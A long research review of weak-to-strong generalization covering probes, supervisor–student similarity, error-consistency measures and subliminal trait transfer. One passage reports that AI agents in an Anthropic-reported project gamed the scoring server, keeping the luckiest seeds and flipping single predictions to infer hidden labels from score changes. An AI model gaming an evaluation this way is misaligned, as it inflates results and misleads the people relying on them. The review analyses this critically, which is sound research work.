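A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses that information to produce its answers.

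Suppose a probe predicts whether a product review is negative. Many negative reviews mention refunds, and the activations will almost certainly record that the word "refund" appeared. The probe can learn to rely on that word and score well, even if the model classifies the review in a different way. Testing the probe on new reviews from the same website wouldn't reveal the problem, because refunds and complaints go together there too.

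To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The researcher shifts the activations along that direction while the model is running, checks whether the answer changes, and then repeats the test with equally large shifts in random directions. If only the probe's direction changes the answer, the model probably relies on something close to what the probe found. The 78% result did not include this test. Running it requires writing to the model's activations as well as reading them, which no ordinary interface allows.

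This matters less to someone who only wants the correct answer. They can read it from a probe and ignore what the model says, as long as the probe stays accurate on questions unlike those it trained on. But claiming that the student knew the answer and suppressed it requires the causal test. The results so far support only the claim that the answer was recoverable.

### Probes trained on weak labels

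A probe can serve as weak supervision only if it can learn from the weak supervisor's labels. EleutherAI's interpretability team tried this with Qwen1.5-0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. The two models come from different developers rather than one family, but the student's weights are open and the methods would also work within a family.

The team used 25 datasets, mostly those of Burns and colleagues, and scored models by how reliably they ranked "yes" examples above "no" examples. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored nearly perfectly, so there was no gap to recover. On each of the other 21, the student outperformed its supervisor.

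Attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed. The team trained two kinds of probe on the student's activations before fine-tuning. One was a logistic regression, and the other gave each example the typical weak label of its 50 nearest neighbours. They used the probes in three ways:

1. They took the probe's predictions as the final answers.

2. They removed the tenth of the training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak labels, then trained the student on the rest.

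3. They replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions and trained the student on those.

All three did worse than plain training overall, though each occasionally beat it on individual datasets. Probes on the middle layers worked slightly better than probes on early or late ones, but no setting made a clear difference. Having the trained student relabel its training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels didn't help consistently either. Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a general benefit.

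EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That is plausible, but the weak labels could also explain the results. A probe trained on them can learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task, and it has far less capacity than the full model to find a better rule. Burns and colleagues also found that probes did worse with weak labels than with correct ones. The student may therefore have knowledge that probes trained on weak labels fail to recover.

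EleutherAI also didn't test the two-step procedure that Burns and colleagues suggested, because it probed the original model rather than one already fine-tuned on weak labels. The negative results are evidence against a quick fix with simple probes, but they reveal little about the 78%.

### Agents that read the student's hidden states

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Wen and colleagues' AI agents had achieved far better results with a 0.5B Qwen model supervising a 4B one. Some of the agents' methods used the 4B model's internals.

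The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, each in its own sandbox with a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. The correct labels stayed outside the sandboxes, and a separate server scored each set of predictions. After five days, about 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

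That method isn't among the five that Wen and colleagues describe in detail:

| Method | What it uses to judge the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | The student's hidden states | 0.93 |
| Posterior label estimation | The student's output probabilities before training | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | The student's embeddings | 0.75 |
| Confidence curriculum | The supervisor's confidence | 0.68 |
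| Learnability smoothing | How quickly the student's loss falls on each example | 0.62 |

The 0.93 method starts with a probe that needs no labels. It works roughly like this:

1. The student reads each pair of answers in both orders, and the method records its hidden states, another name for its activations.

2. A probe on each layer looks for a direction that gives consistent verdicts. If it puts the chance that answer A is better at 80%, it should put the chance for B at 20% when the order is reversed. The method keeps the layer where this works best.

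3. The probe can't tell which end of its direction means "better". The method chooses the end that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.

4. Examples on which probe and supervisor agree count for more in training, and the others count for very little. The student trains on this reweighted set for one pass, still with the supervisor's labels.

5. The method then makes small random changes to a limited set of the student's weights and moves towards those that make its predictions more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places.

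6. It repeats all this with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions.

The supervisor has a fairly small role, which is to set the direction of the probe and supply labels for one pass of training. Much of the rest depends on the student's own consistency. That is encouraging if the most consistent distinction in the student's activations is the one people care about, but consistency doesn't guarantee that it is. A probe that simply detected the longer answer would be consistent too, since its output would also flip when the answers swapped places. If the supervisor usually preferred longer answers, its labels wouldn't reveal the mistake.

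Overlap density is simpler. It takes one embedding per example, a list of numbers from a fixed layer of the untrained student, and uses it to rate each weak label. A label rates higher if a classifier trained on other examples can predict it from the embedding, if neighbouring examples have the same label, if the example has many close neighbours, and if the supervisor was moderately uncertain about it. The method then trains the student on the best-rated half of the labels. An isolated mistake tends to differ from the labels around it, so the method will often drop it. But if the supervisor makes the same mistake every time a certain kind of answer appears, the wrong labels will match their neighbours and may well survive.

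EleutherAI's filter used much the same idea and achieved little. Differences in the task, the models or the share of data removed could explain the gap. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so a method could adapt to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set effectively served as a tuning set. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR rose. The reported scores therefore probably overestimate what the methods would achieve on fresh data, and Anthropic's transfer tests on other tasks and a larger model gave mixed results.

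The table also only weakly supports the case for reading internals. The best of the five methods reads hidden states, but its score comes from the whole procedure, including the evolutionary search and the averaging of 16 students. Posterior label estimation, which uses only output probabilities, did slightly better than overlap density, which uses embeddings. Every method required control over how fine-tuning was run, so the project is stronger evidence for open weights than for probes.

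### Predicting the gain from representations

If internal access shows what a student can learn from a given supervisor, researchers should be able to predict the result before they train anything. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives such a prediction from the activations of both models.

Let y be the list of correct labels for the training examples. From each model's activations on those examples, Xue and colleagues compute a matrix, P_w for the weak model and P_s for the strong one. Multiplying a list of labels by the matrix keeps, roughly, the part that a simple classifier could fit using that model's main features. The supervisor's labels are then about P_w·y. A student trained on them predicts about P_s·P_w·y, while the strong ceiling predicts about P_s·y. The difference between ceiling and student is

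P_s · (I − P_w) · y

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves labels unchanged. The student falls short where the supervisor misses something (I − P_w) that the student's features could have captured (P_s). The size of P_s(I − P_w) therefore gives a measure of how badly this supervisor could hold back this student, and computing it takes no correct labels.

One of their toy examples shows how a student can outperform its supervisor under this theory. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the correct label is a number y with variance 1, and the supervisor's only feature mixes y with unrelated noise z of the same variance. If the mix is 80% signal by variance, the supervisor's best prediction is 0.8y + 0.4z, with a mean squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. The student has a clean feature for y and none for z, so when it is trained on the supervisor's predictions, it copies the underestimate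 of y but not the noise. It learns 0.8y, and its error is only 0.2² = 0.04.

The measure predicted student error reasonably well in practice. In one experiment, 28 smaller language models each supervised Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension, and students made more errors where the measure was higher. Among the smaller supervisors, the measure still tracked the student's error, while size predicted it poorly. The measure could therefore replace many of the training runs needed to choose a supervisor from a range of model sizes.

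Each experiment kept the strong model fixed, so the results show that the measure can rank supervisors for a given student, but not that it can predict whether a new student will do well. A more serious limit for the larger question is that the calculation needs the supervisor's activations, which nobody can obtain from a human supervisor.

Theories of this kind also tend to assume that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* treats weak supervision as a way of eliciting latent knowledge, and its mathematical model assumes that the strong student knows the task's features from pre-training. The paper can therefore explain how weak labels might bring out this knowledge, but it can't show whether a real model has it.

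Researchers can test that assumption with checkpoints saved during pre-training. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B to predict which answers people found more helpful or more harmless. Small models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B were the supervisors. Students from the earliest checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints succeeded, and after that accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. For Pythia, the failures were concentrated in about the first 15 checkpoints, which cover only around 3% of pre-training because its developers saved the early checkpoints very close together. At least on this task, a student seems to acquire what it needs to outperform its supervisor quite early in pre-training.

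Yao and colleagues also trained probes on correct labels at each checkpoint and compared their accuracy with that of the weakly supervised students. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for, over the first 50 checkpoints:

| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
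| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probes are substantially more predictive than evaluation loss, which measures how well the checkpoint predicts text in general. This is true in three of the four cases, but for OLMo on helpfulness the two measures were about equally good.

The correlation is less informative than it looks. Almost everything about a model improves early in pre-training, so two measures of quality will rise together even if neither depends on the other. The paper also describes its students as a linear layer on top of a frozen model. In that case, each student is a probe trained on weak labels instead of correct ones, so the two should rise and fall together. A more convincing test would fine-tune the whole student and use only checkpoints from after its accuracy levels off, to see whether the probe still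 identifies the better ones.

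## The objection: supervisor and student learned from the same text

In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-1B supervised Pythia-6.9B. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on the same text in the same order. This allows a clean comparison of sizes, but it also makes the supervisor similar to its student in a way that a person supervising a superhuman model might not be.

The main objection to the method is that the supervisor and student learned from the same text. An experiment on weak supervision should vary the supervisor's ability and keep everything else as it would be in the real case. Using one model family does hold much else fixed, but it may also make the supervisor and student unrealistically similar.

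The similarity between supervisor and student could make weak supervision look easier than it is. Suppose a small model labels chatbot answers as helpful or unhelpful and gets a fifth of them wrong. The large model has probably formed a similar concept of helpfulness from the same text, so mostly correct labels are enough to pick out that concept. A superhuman model might have learned in a very different way and have no simple counterpart to what a person means by "helpful", in which case it would learn less from equally accurate labels.

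Shared errors complicate this. If both models wrongly prefer long answers, nothing leads the student to correct the supervisor's mistake. A human supervisor's mistakes might look more like noise, which the student could ignore, or they might follow a rule that the student learns to copy. We can't tell by argument alone which way the bias goes. Similarity between models does matter, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) finds that it is related both to how much a student gains and to how a model judge scores other models.

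Testing more sizes from the same family doesn't answer this objection, because the supervisor and student in every pair still learned from the same text. Even a perfectly regular trend in PGR across the pairs could depend on that shared text.

The objection is easy to overstate, though, because a superhuman model would probably also learn from a great deal of human writing, and human ratings might shape its later training. It would therefore have something in common with its human supervisors. How much of the similarity between models in one family they would lack depends on where that similarity comes from.

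### Four sources of likeness

If a misconception is common in the training data, every model in the family is trained on many copies of it. The small model may repeat it, and the large one may too, unless it has also learned from the corrections. Models from different developers are also somewhat alike in this way, because developers all use text from the public web, though they select and filter it differently.

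**Shared tokenizer and architecture.** Tokens are often whole words or large parts of words, so questions about the letters in a word are awkward for small and large models alike, while a person can just look at the letters. Architecture may matter less. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching to Mamba, a quite different architecture, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

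Developers often post-train the base models in a family into chat models using similar instructions, ratings and methods. This can give the chat models the same style preferences, or the same habits when they are unsure. Burns and colleagues avoided this source of similarity by using base models. Debate experiments usually can't use base models because they need models that follow instructions.

A developer can make a small model from a large one by pruning or distillation. Pruning removes parts of the large network and keeps the rest, so the small model inherits some of the large model's weights. Distillation doesn't require the two models to share any weights.

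Direct descent is the only connection that would clearly be absent, in all its forms, between a person and a superhuman model. It is also the easiest to overlook, because you can't tell it from a model's name or size.

### Llama-3.2-1B comes from the model it supervises

Jeon and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B to supervise Llama-3.1-8B. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the announcement of the smaller models, the 1B model is a descendant of that same 8B model. Meta made it in three stages:

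1. It pruned Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, removing parts of the network and adjusting the remaining weights.

2. It pre-trained the smaller network using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. For each token, these outputs are scores for every possible next token, so they contain far more information than the one token that actually came next.

3. For the chat version, it used a post-training recipe similar to the one for Llama 3.1.

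The supervisor in this experiment is therefore a cut-down version of its student, trained further to match the student's predictions. The 3B model in the middle of Jeon and colleagues' bootstrapping chain also derives from that student, so the chain consists of one model and two smaller models made from it.

It's unclear how much of the original 8B network remains in the 1B model. Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, reports pre-training on up to nine trillion tokens from a new mix of public data, which is enough to change the inherited weights a great deal. The 1B model's descent from the 8B model may partly explain why only 1.59 points separated the supervisor from the strong ceiling, but the gap would also be small if all models soon reached a limit on the task.

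In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, Llama3.2-3B supervised Llama3-8B. This pair is a little less closely related, because Llama3-8B is an earlier release than the 8B model that Meta pruned to make the 3B.

When one model is built from another, the two can make almost the same mistakes. Meta built its 90B vision model by adding image-processing components to a Llama 3.1 text model, and it left the language weights unchanged while training those components. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the chat version of the vision model with Llama 3.1 70B on four-option questions. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. This is an extreme case. To make the 1B model, by contrast, Meta shrank the network and retrained its language weights.

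Kim and colleagues also found 99.87% agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, and knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Choosing two models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that they are unrelated.

Llama's history also can't be used to infer how other families were trained. A small Gemma or Qwen3 model could have gotten its weights from a larger model, only its training targets, or only the targets used in its chat training. In the last case, the base model of the same size would have gotten neither weights nor targets from a larger model. Researchers need to check the developer's technical report for each model size, and check the base and chat versions separately.

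### Shared weights and subliminal learning

Descent raises a further problem because a supervisor's labels may pass on more than they appear to contain. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

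Their explanation relied on teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs on the training text respond to a change in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. When the student learns to match them, one small step of training changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

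δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. If imitation moves the student along the teacher's direction at all, the student therefore moves towards the teacher, even if the text is only numbers. The argument fails if the student started from unrelated weights, because δ is then neither small nor the change that produced the trait. Cloud and colleagues could not transfer traits between independently initialized models, which fits this.

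On this account, most size ladders would be fairly safe. Models of different sizes have different numbers of weights, so they can't start from the same set of weights, even if they are trained on identical text. A pruned model is a partial exception because it keeps some of the larger model's weights.

But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied what two base models have in common and found that subliminal learning does not require the same initial weights, order of training data, corpus, size or architecture. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, and as possible between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The LoRA paper attributes the effect to a particular method of fine-tuning, which trains a small set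 of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Shared weights probably make hidden transfer more likely, but it could still happen between unrelated models. The risk is probably smaller when the supervisor provides only yes-or-no labels, which can carry little other information. The concern is greater when a small model writes whole answers for a larger one to learn from, because the student might pick up habits from its supervisor that it would not pick up from answers written by people.

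### Measuring whether two models fail together

To find out how alike two models are, researchers can't simply count how often they agree, because any two accurate models agree on most questions. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be

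c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies. Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Take a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student with 85%. The expected agreement is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64. If they actually agree on 82% of questions, k is (0.82 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.5. This fully determines how their right and wrong answers overlap:

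| | Independent errors | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Only the student right | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| Only the supervisor right | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| Both wrong | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The two models fail together on three times as many questions as they would if their errors were independent. The share of questions on which the supervisor could correct the student falls from 10.5% to 1.5%, although neither model's accuracy has changed.

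The score can't reach 1 when the two models' accuracies differ, which makes it awkward for weak-to-strong research. The student in this example is wrong on 15% of questions, so both models can be wrong on at most 15%, and k can't exceed 0.58. With a supervisor at 60% and a student at 95%, the limit is about 0.15. A low score for a pair with a wide accuracy gap may therefore reflect the gap more than any difference in how the models fail. Comparisons between related and unrelated pairs should use pairs with similar supervisor accuracies and similar student accuracies.

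Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each model gives. Two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect 1. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, fixes this and also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σᵢ p₁(i) · p₂(i)

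Here p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · m

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities on the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1), the chance of hitting the same wrong option at random. CAPA then has the same form as k. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would, and a negative score means that they agree less.

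Suppose the questions in the worked example have four options and both models are always certain of their answers. Expected agreement is then 0.595 + 0.045/3 = 0.61. If the two models always pick the same wrong option when both fail, observed agreement is 82% and CAPA is 0.54. If they pick wrong options at random, they agree on a third of the shared failures, so observed agreement falls to 73% and CAPA to 0.31. Error consistency is 0.5 in both cases. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the two measures are equal if the models give plain answers without probabilities.

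### How much more alike relatives are

The largest comparison is by Kim and colleagues, who used public results from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They took the cases in which both models were wrong and measured how often the wrong answers were the same. They then estimated by regression how much a shared company, a shared architecture and higher accuracy each add:

| | HuggingFace leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
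|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | Not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On the HuggingFace data, two models from the same company with the same architecture would agree on about 54% of shared errors, compared with 40% for an unrelated pair. This is a real difference, but unrelated models already agree far more often than the 13% expected by chance. Most of the agreement between two related models would therefore also appear if either were paired with an average model from another company.

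The figure for architecture probably reflects some shared weights as well as shared design, because the HuggingFace leaderboard contains many fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, and two versions of the same base model have most of their weights in common. The regression also shows less agreement between models that differ more in size, so the smallest and largest models in a family should be less alike than models of adjacent sizes.

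Family makes a much larger difference in Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, who looked at the kinds of mistakes that models make. They collected wrong solutions to about 15,000 maths problems from three small Qwen2.5 models and three small Llama models, and had GPT-4o-mini label what went wrong in each. They did the same for a large model from each family. They then ranked the kinds of failure by frequency and calculated how well the rankings matched, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation:

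| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Shared among the ten commonest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 8 |
| Three Qwen models pooled | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Three Llama models pooled | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 8 |
| Three Llama models pooled | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 9 |
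| Three Qwen models pooled | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 | 4 |

The within-family figures of 0.91 and 0.88 are much higher than the cross-family figures of 0.43 and 0.46, but they come from pooling three small models, whereas a weak-to-strong experiment usually has one supervisor. The single models score between 0.74 and 0.84, and Wu and colleagues give no cross-family figure for single models to compare with these.

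These correlations also don't show that related models fail on the same problems. Two models could each make half their mistakes in arithmetic and half by misreading the question, yet never fail on the same problem. Their failure profiles would match perfectly, but their error consistency would be below zero. Overlap on individual problems matters more directly for training on weak labels. A shared profile does suggest that both models tend to go wrong for similar reasons, which is closer to the original objection.

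Wu and colleagues hypothesize that shared architecture, tokenizer and training explain the match. Using the large model's outputs to train the small one doesn't obviously make the match closer. Meta trained Llama-3.2-1B this way, using outputs from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the 1B model's profile matches the 70B model's slightly less well than the smallest Qwen model's profile matches that of its own large relative. The Llama supervisor is also smaller than the Qwen one, which may hide an effect of this training.

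### The reply that all capable models are converging

If models from all developers increasingly make the same mistakes, choosing the supervisor and student from one family is not much worse than choosing them from two. Goel and colleagues found a trend of this kind in 130 models from a public leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers, which excludes most pairs where one model was derived from the other. On both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

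CAPA may exaggerate this trend, because it depends on how confident the models are. Two models that give identical answers to yes-or-no questions and are right 80% of the time have a CAPA of about 0.26 if each puts a probability of 80% on its chosen answers, but a CAPA of 1 if each is certain. Models that become more confident as they improve could therefore get higher CAPA scores without changing their answers. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, and Kim and colleagues, whose measure ignores probabilities, also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors.

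Some of this agreement could be harmless. As Kim and colleagues point out, some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and better models may prefer them. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would agree on an answer that is right but marked wrong.

The convergence finding is also less relevant to weak supervision than it first appears, because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy, while a weak supervisor and its student differ in accuracy by design. Convergence is strongest between two accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, when one model's accuracy is a standard deviation above average and the other's is a standard deviation below, the pair agrees on shared errors about two to three points less often than an average pair.

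The reply weakens the case for mixing families as a remedy. If a Llama supervisor and a Qwen student already share many errors, replacing a Qwen supervisor with a Llama one removes only part of the similarity between supervisor and student. But the reply doesn't show that people share those errors too. If models are becoming more like one another without becoming more like people, every experiment with a model as supervisor has the same problem, whichever families it uses.

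Kim and colleagues have some evidence on this from a different task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and compared the differences across models. For two models of average quality from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Sharing a company added only about 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The models apparently depart from human judgment in similar ways. But the calculation subtracts the same human rating from both models, so any error in that rating makes the models look more alike than they are. The human ratings are also subjective and cover only 450 résumé-job pairs. Several independent human ratings of each pair would help separate the models' shared biases from one rater's errors.

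### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments differ from supervising superhuman models. These differences do not have the same causes or remedies as the similarity between models in the same family, though critics sometimes conflate them.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls one difference between current experiments and the superhuman case imitation saliency. A superhuman model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including what they get wrong. When people then train it on their own labels, it may most easily learn to give the answer a human rater would give. Today's strong students have had no comparable training in predicting the answers of small models. They copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, but a superhuman model would probably learn to copy more readily, which would make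 current results too optimistic.

Similarity between models in the same family might reduce this problem. If a student already represents a task much as its supervisor does, it may reproduce the supervisor's mistakes more easily. A related pair could therefore model the real case better than an unrelated pair in this one respect, even though the similarity has a different origin. This should be tested before anyone relies on it, because the large model in a family has not learned to predict the small one.

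Pretraining leakage occurs when the student's training text already contains human demonstrations of the skill being tested. People can do the tasks in these experiments and have written about them at length. GPT-4's training text, for example, very probably included questions similar to the simple science questions in one of the 22 language datasets. The weak labels therefore only need to bring out a skill that people demonstrated in that text. The text would contain no demonstrations of a superhuman skill, which a model might instead acquire through reinforcement learning, for example. Burns and colleagues expect that such skills could be harder to bring out.

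Replacing the supervisor doesn't remove leakage, because the student has still read the same text. A Llama supervisor, a Gemma supervisor and a schoolchild would all be drawing on the same human demonstrations in a Qwen student. Different changes to an experiment should affect the three problems roughly like this:

| Change to the experiment | Family likeness | Imitation saliency | Pretraining leakage |
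|---|---|---|---|
| Take the supervisor from another developer | Lower | Probably little change | No change |
| Use people as supervisors | Absent | More realistic | No change |
| First train the student to predict the supervisor's answers | Possibly higher | More realistic | No change |
| Keep the task out of the student's training data | No change | Probably little change | Lower |

Burns and colleagues tried the last of these with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students had been pretrained with DINO, a method that trains a network on images without any labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, the students classified images much more accurately than AlexNet did. Weak supervision can therefore bring out an ability that was never demonstrated in the student's pretraining. The supervisor and students also weren't two sizes of one model, so the result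 doesn't depend on their being from the same family. But sorting photographs into categories that people chose is still a task people do well, and its labels are easy to check.

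## Does similarity raise or lower what the student gains?

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, which had 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two DINO students. The students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their own ceilings, so a supervisor evidently doesn't have to resemble its student. It is less clear whether resemblance helps.

Sharing concepts with the supervisor could raise the student's gain by making the intended task easier to recover from flawed labels. But if the two models also share errors, the supervisor's labels would leave those errors uncorrected, which could lower the gain. The supervisor's correct labels may also add little, because they may mostly cover examples the student already gets right.

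Suppose a student would get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong before training, and its supervisor mislabels 30 of the 100:

| | Closely related supervisor | Supervisor with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Student's mistakes that the labels correct | 0 | 14 |
| Student's mistakes that the labels repeat | 20 | 6 |
| New mistakes in the labels | 10 | 24 |

A student that copied every label would score 70% with either supervisor. The independent supervisor provides 14 more corrections but also 14 more new mistakes, so it is better only if the student accepts correct labels more readily than incorrect ones. A similar supervisor could still be better if sharing its concepts helps the student tell which labels are correct.

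### Twelve pairs on fifteen tasks

Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects the student's gain in 12 pairs of models. They combined four supervisors (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-2) with three students (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They ran each pair on 15 of the founding study's language tasks, for a total of 180 training runs. The training followed the standard design and used the auxiliary confidence loss. Before training each student on weak labels, they trained a simple classifier on top of it to find its starting accuracy, and used CAPA to measure how similar its answers were to the supervisor's. A student's gain was its final accuracy minus its starting accuracy.

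Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But a student also has more to gain from a supervisor that is far more accurate than it is. When Goel and colleagues controlled for this accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Similarity then accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gain (0.35 squared).

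If the remaining correlation is causal, the objection to one-family experiments partly reverses, because they would underestimate what a student could gain from a less similar supervisor of the same accuracy.

These are the average accuracies over all runs:

| | Accuracy | Above starting student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 75.1% | |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | +7.4 |
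| Strong ceiling | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Supervisor and ceiling model combined | 89.2% | +14.1 |

The last row counts an item as correct if either model got it right. Goel and colleagues present it as a higher ceiling, since a student could in principle learn from both sources. This ceiling is generous, because picking the right model on each item requires an answer key.

The supervisor, despite being called "weak", is more accurate than the student is at the start. The student is "strong" only in the sense that training on correct labels would improve it further. Goel and colleagues also tried three weaker supervisors, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, but dropped them because some students lost accuracy. They attribute the losses to these supervisors being less accurate than the students were at the start. The correlation therefore excludes these cases, although a person supervising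 a superhuman model could well be in the same position.

### What the supervisor passed on

Goel and colleagues attribute the correlation to complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor has knowledge the student lacks and can learn from it. To test this, they sorted the test items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each got them right, then checked the trained student's answers in each group. The shares of items below follow from the average accuracies above.

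| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of items | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12.2% |

On items that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was correct 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, because the knowledge must have come from the student itself. On items that only the supervisor got right, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

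These percentages are accuracies on two groups of very different size, not shares of the gain. Elicited answers contribute about 7.2 points to the student's overall accuracy (71.9% of 10.0), and answers passed on by the supervisor contribute about 1.2 (42.2% of 2.9). The student followed its supervisor more often when the supervisor was right (42%) than when it was wrong (28%), which is the condition for a dissimilar supervisor to help.

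Some of the 42.2% is probably noise. Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on a different set of correctly labelled examples changes about 10% of its answers, and they use this to explain the 12.2% in the last row. But these changes are probably concentrated on borderline items, where two models often disagree. If 10% of answers change and accuracy stays the same, about 5% of all items go from wrong to right. The ceiling model is wrong on only 13.7% of items, so a retrained copy could correct roughly a third of its mistakes without a supervisor. This is a rough estimate, since the 10% isn't specific to the ceiling models. A better baseline would be the accuracy of a second ceiling model on the items that only the supervisor got right.

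The student also followed its supervisor more closely on the examples it trained on than on new test items, where it relied much more on its own knowledge. On the training examples, it was right on 59% of the items that only the supervisor got right and 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right.

### Comparing tasks rather than pairs

Goel and colleagues note that similarity depends mainly on the task and varies little between pairs of models on the same task. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks, and is of little help in choosing between a related and an unrelated supervisor for a given task.

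Differences between tasks could produce the correlation without any transfer of complementary knowledge. If the starting student is barely better than guessing on a task, its answers will have little in common with its supervisor's, and it has a lot of room to improve. If it already scores 93%, its answers will probably resemble a good supervisor's, and it can gain only a few points. Controlling for the accuracy gap removes some of this effect, but a student's room for improvement also depends on its ceiling.

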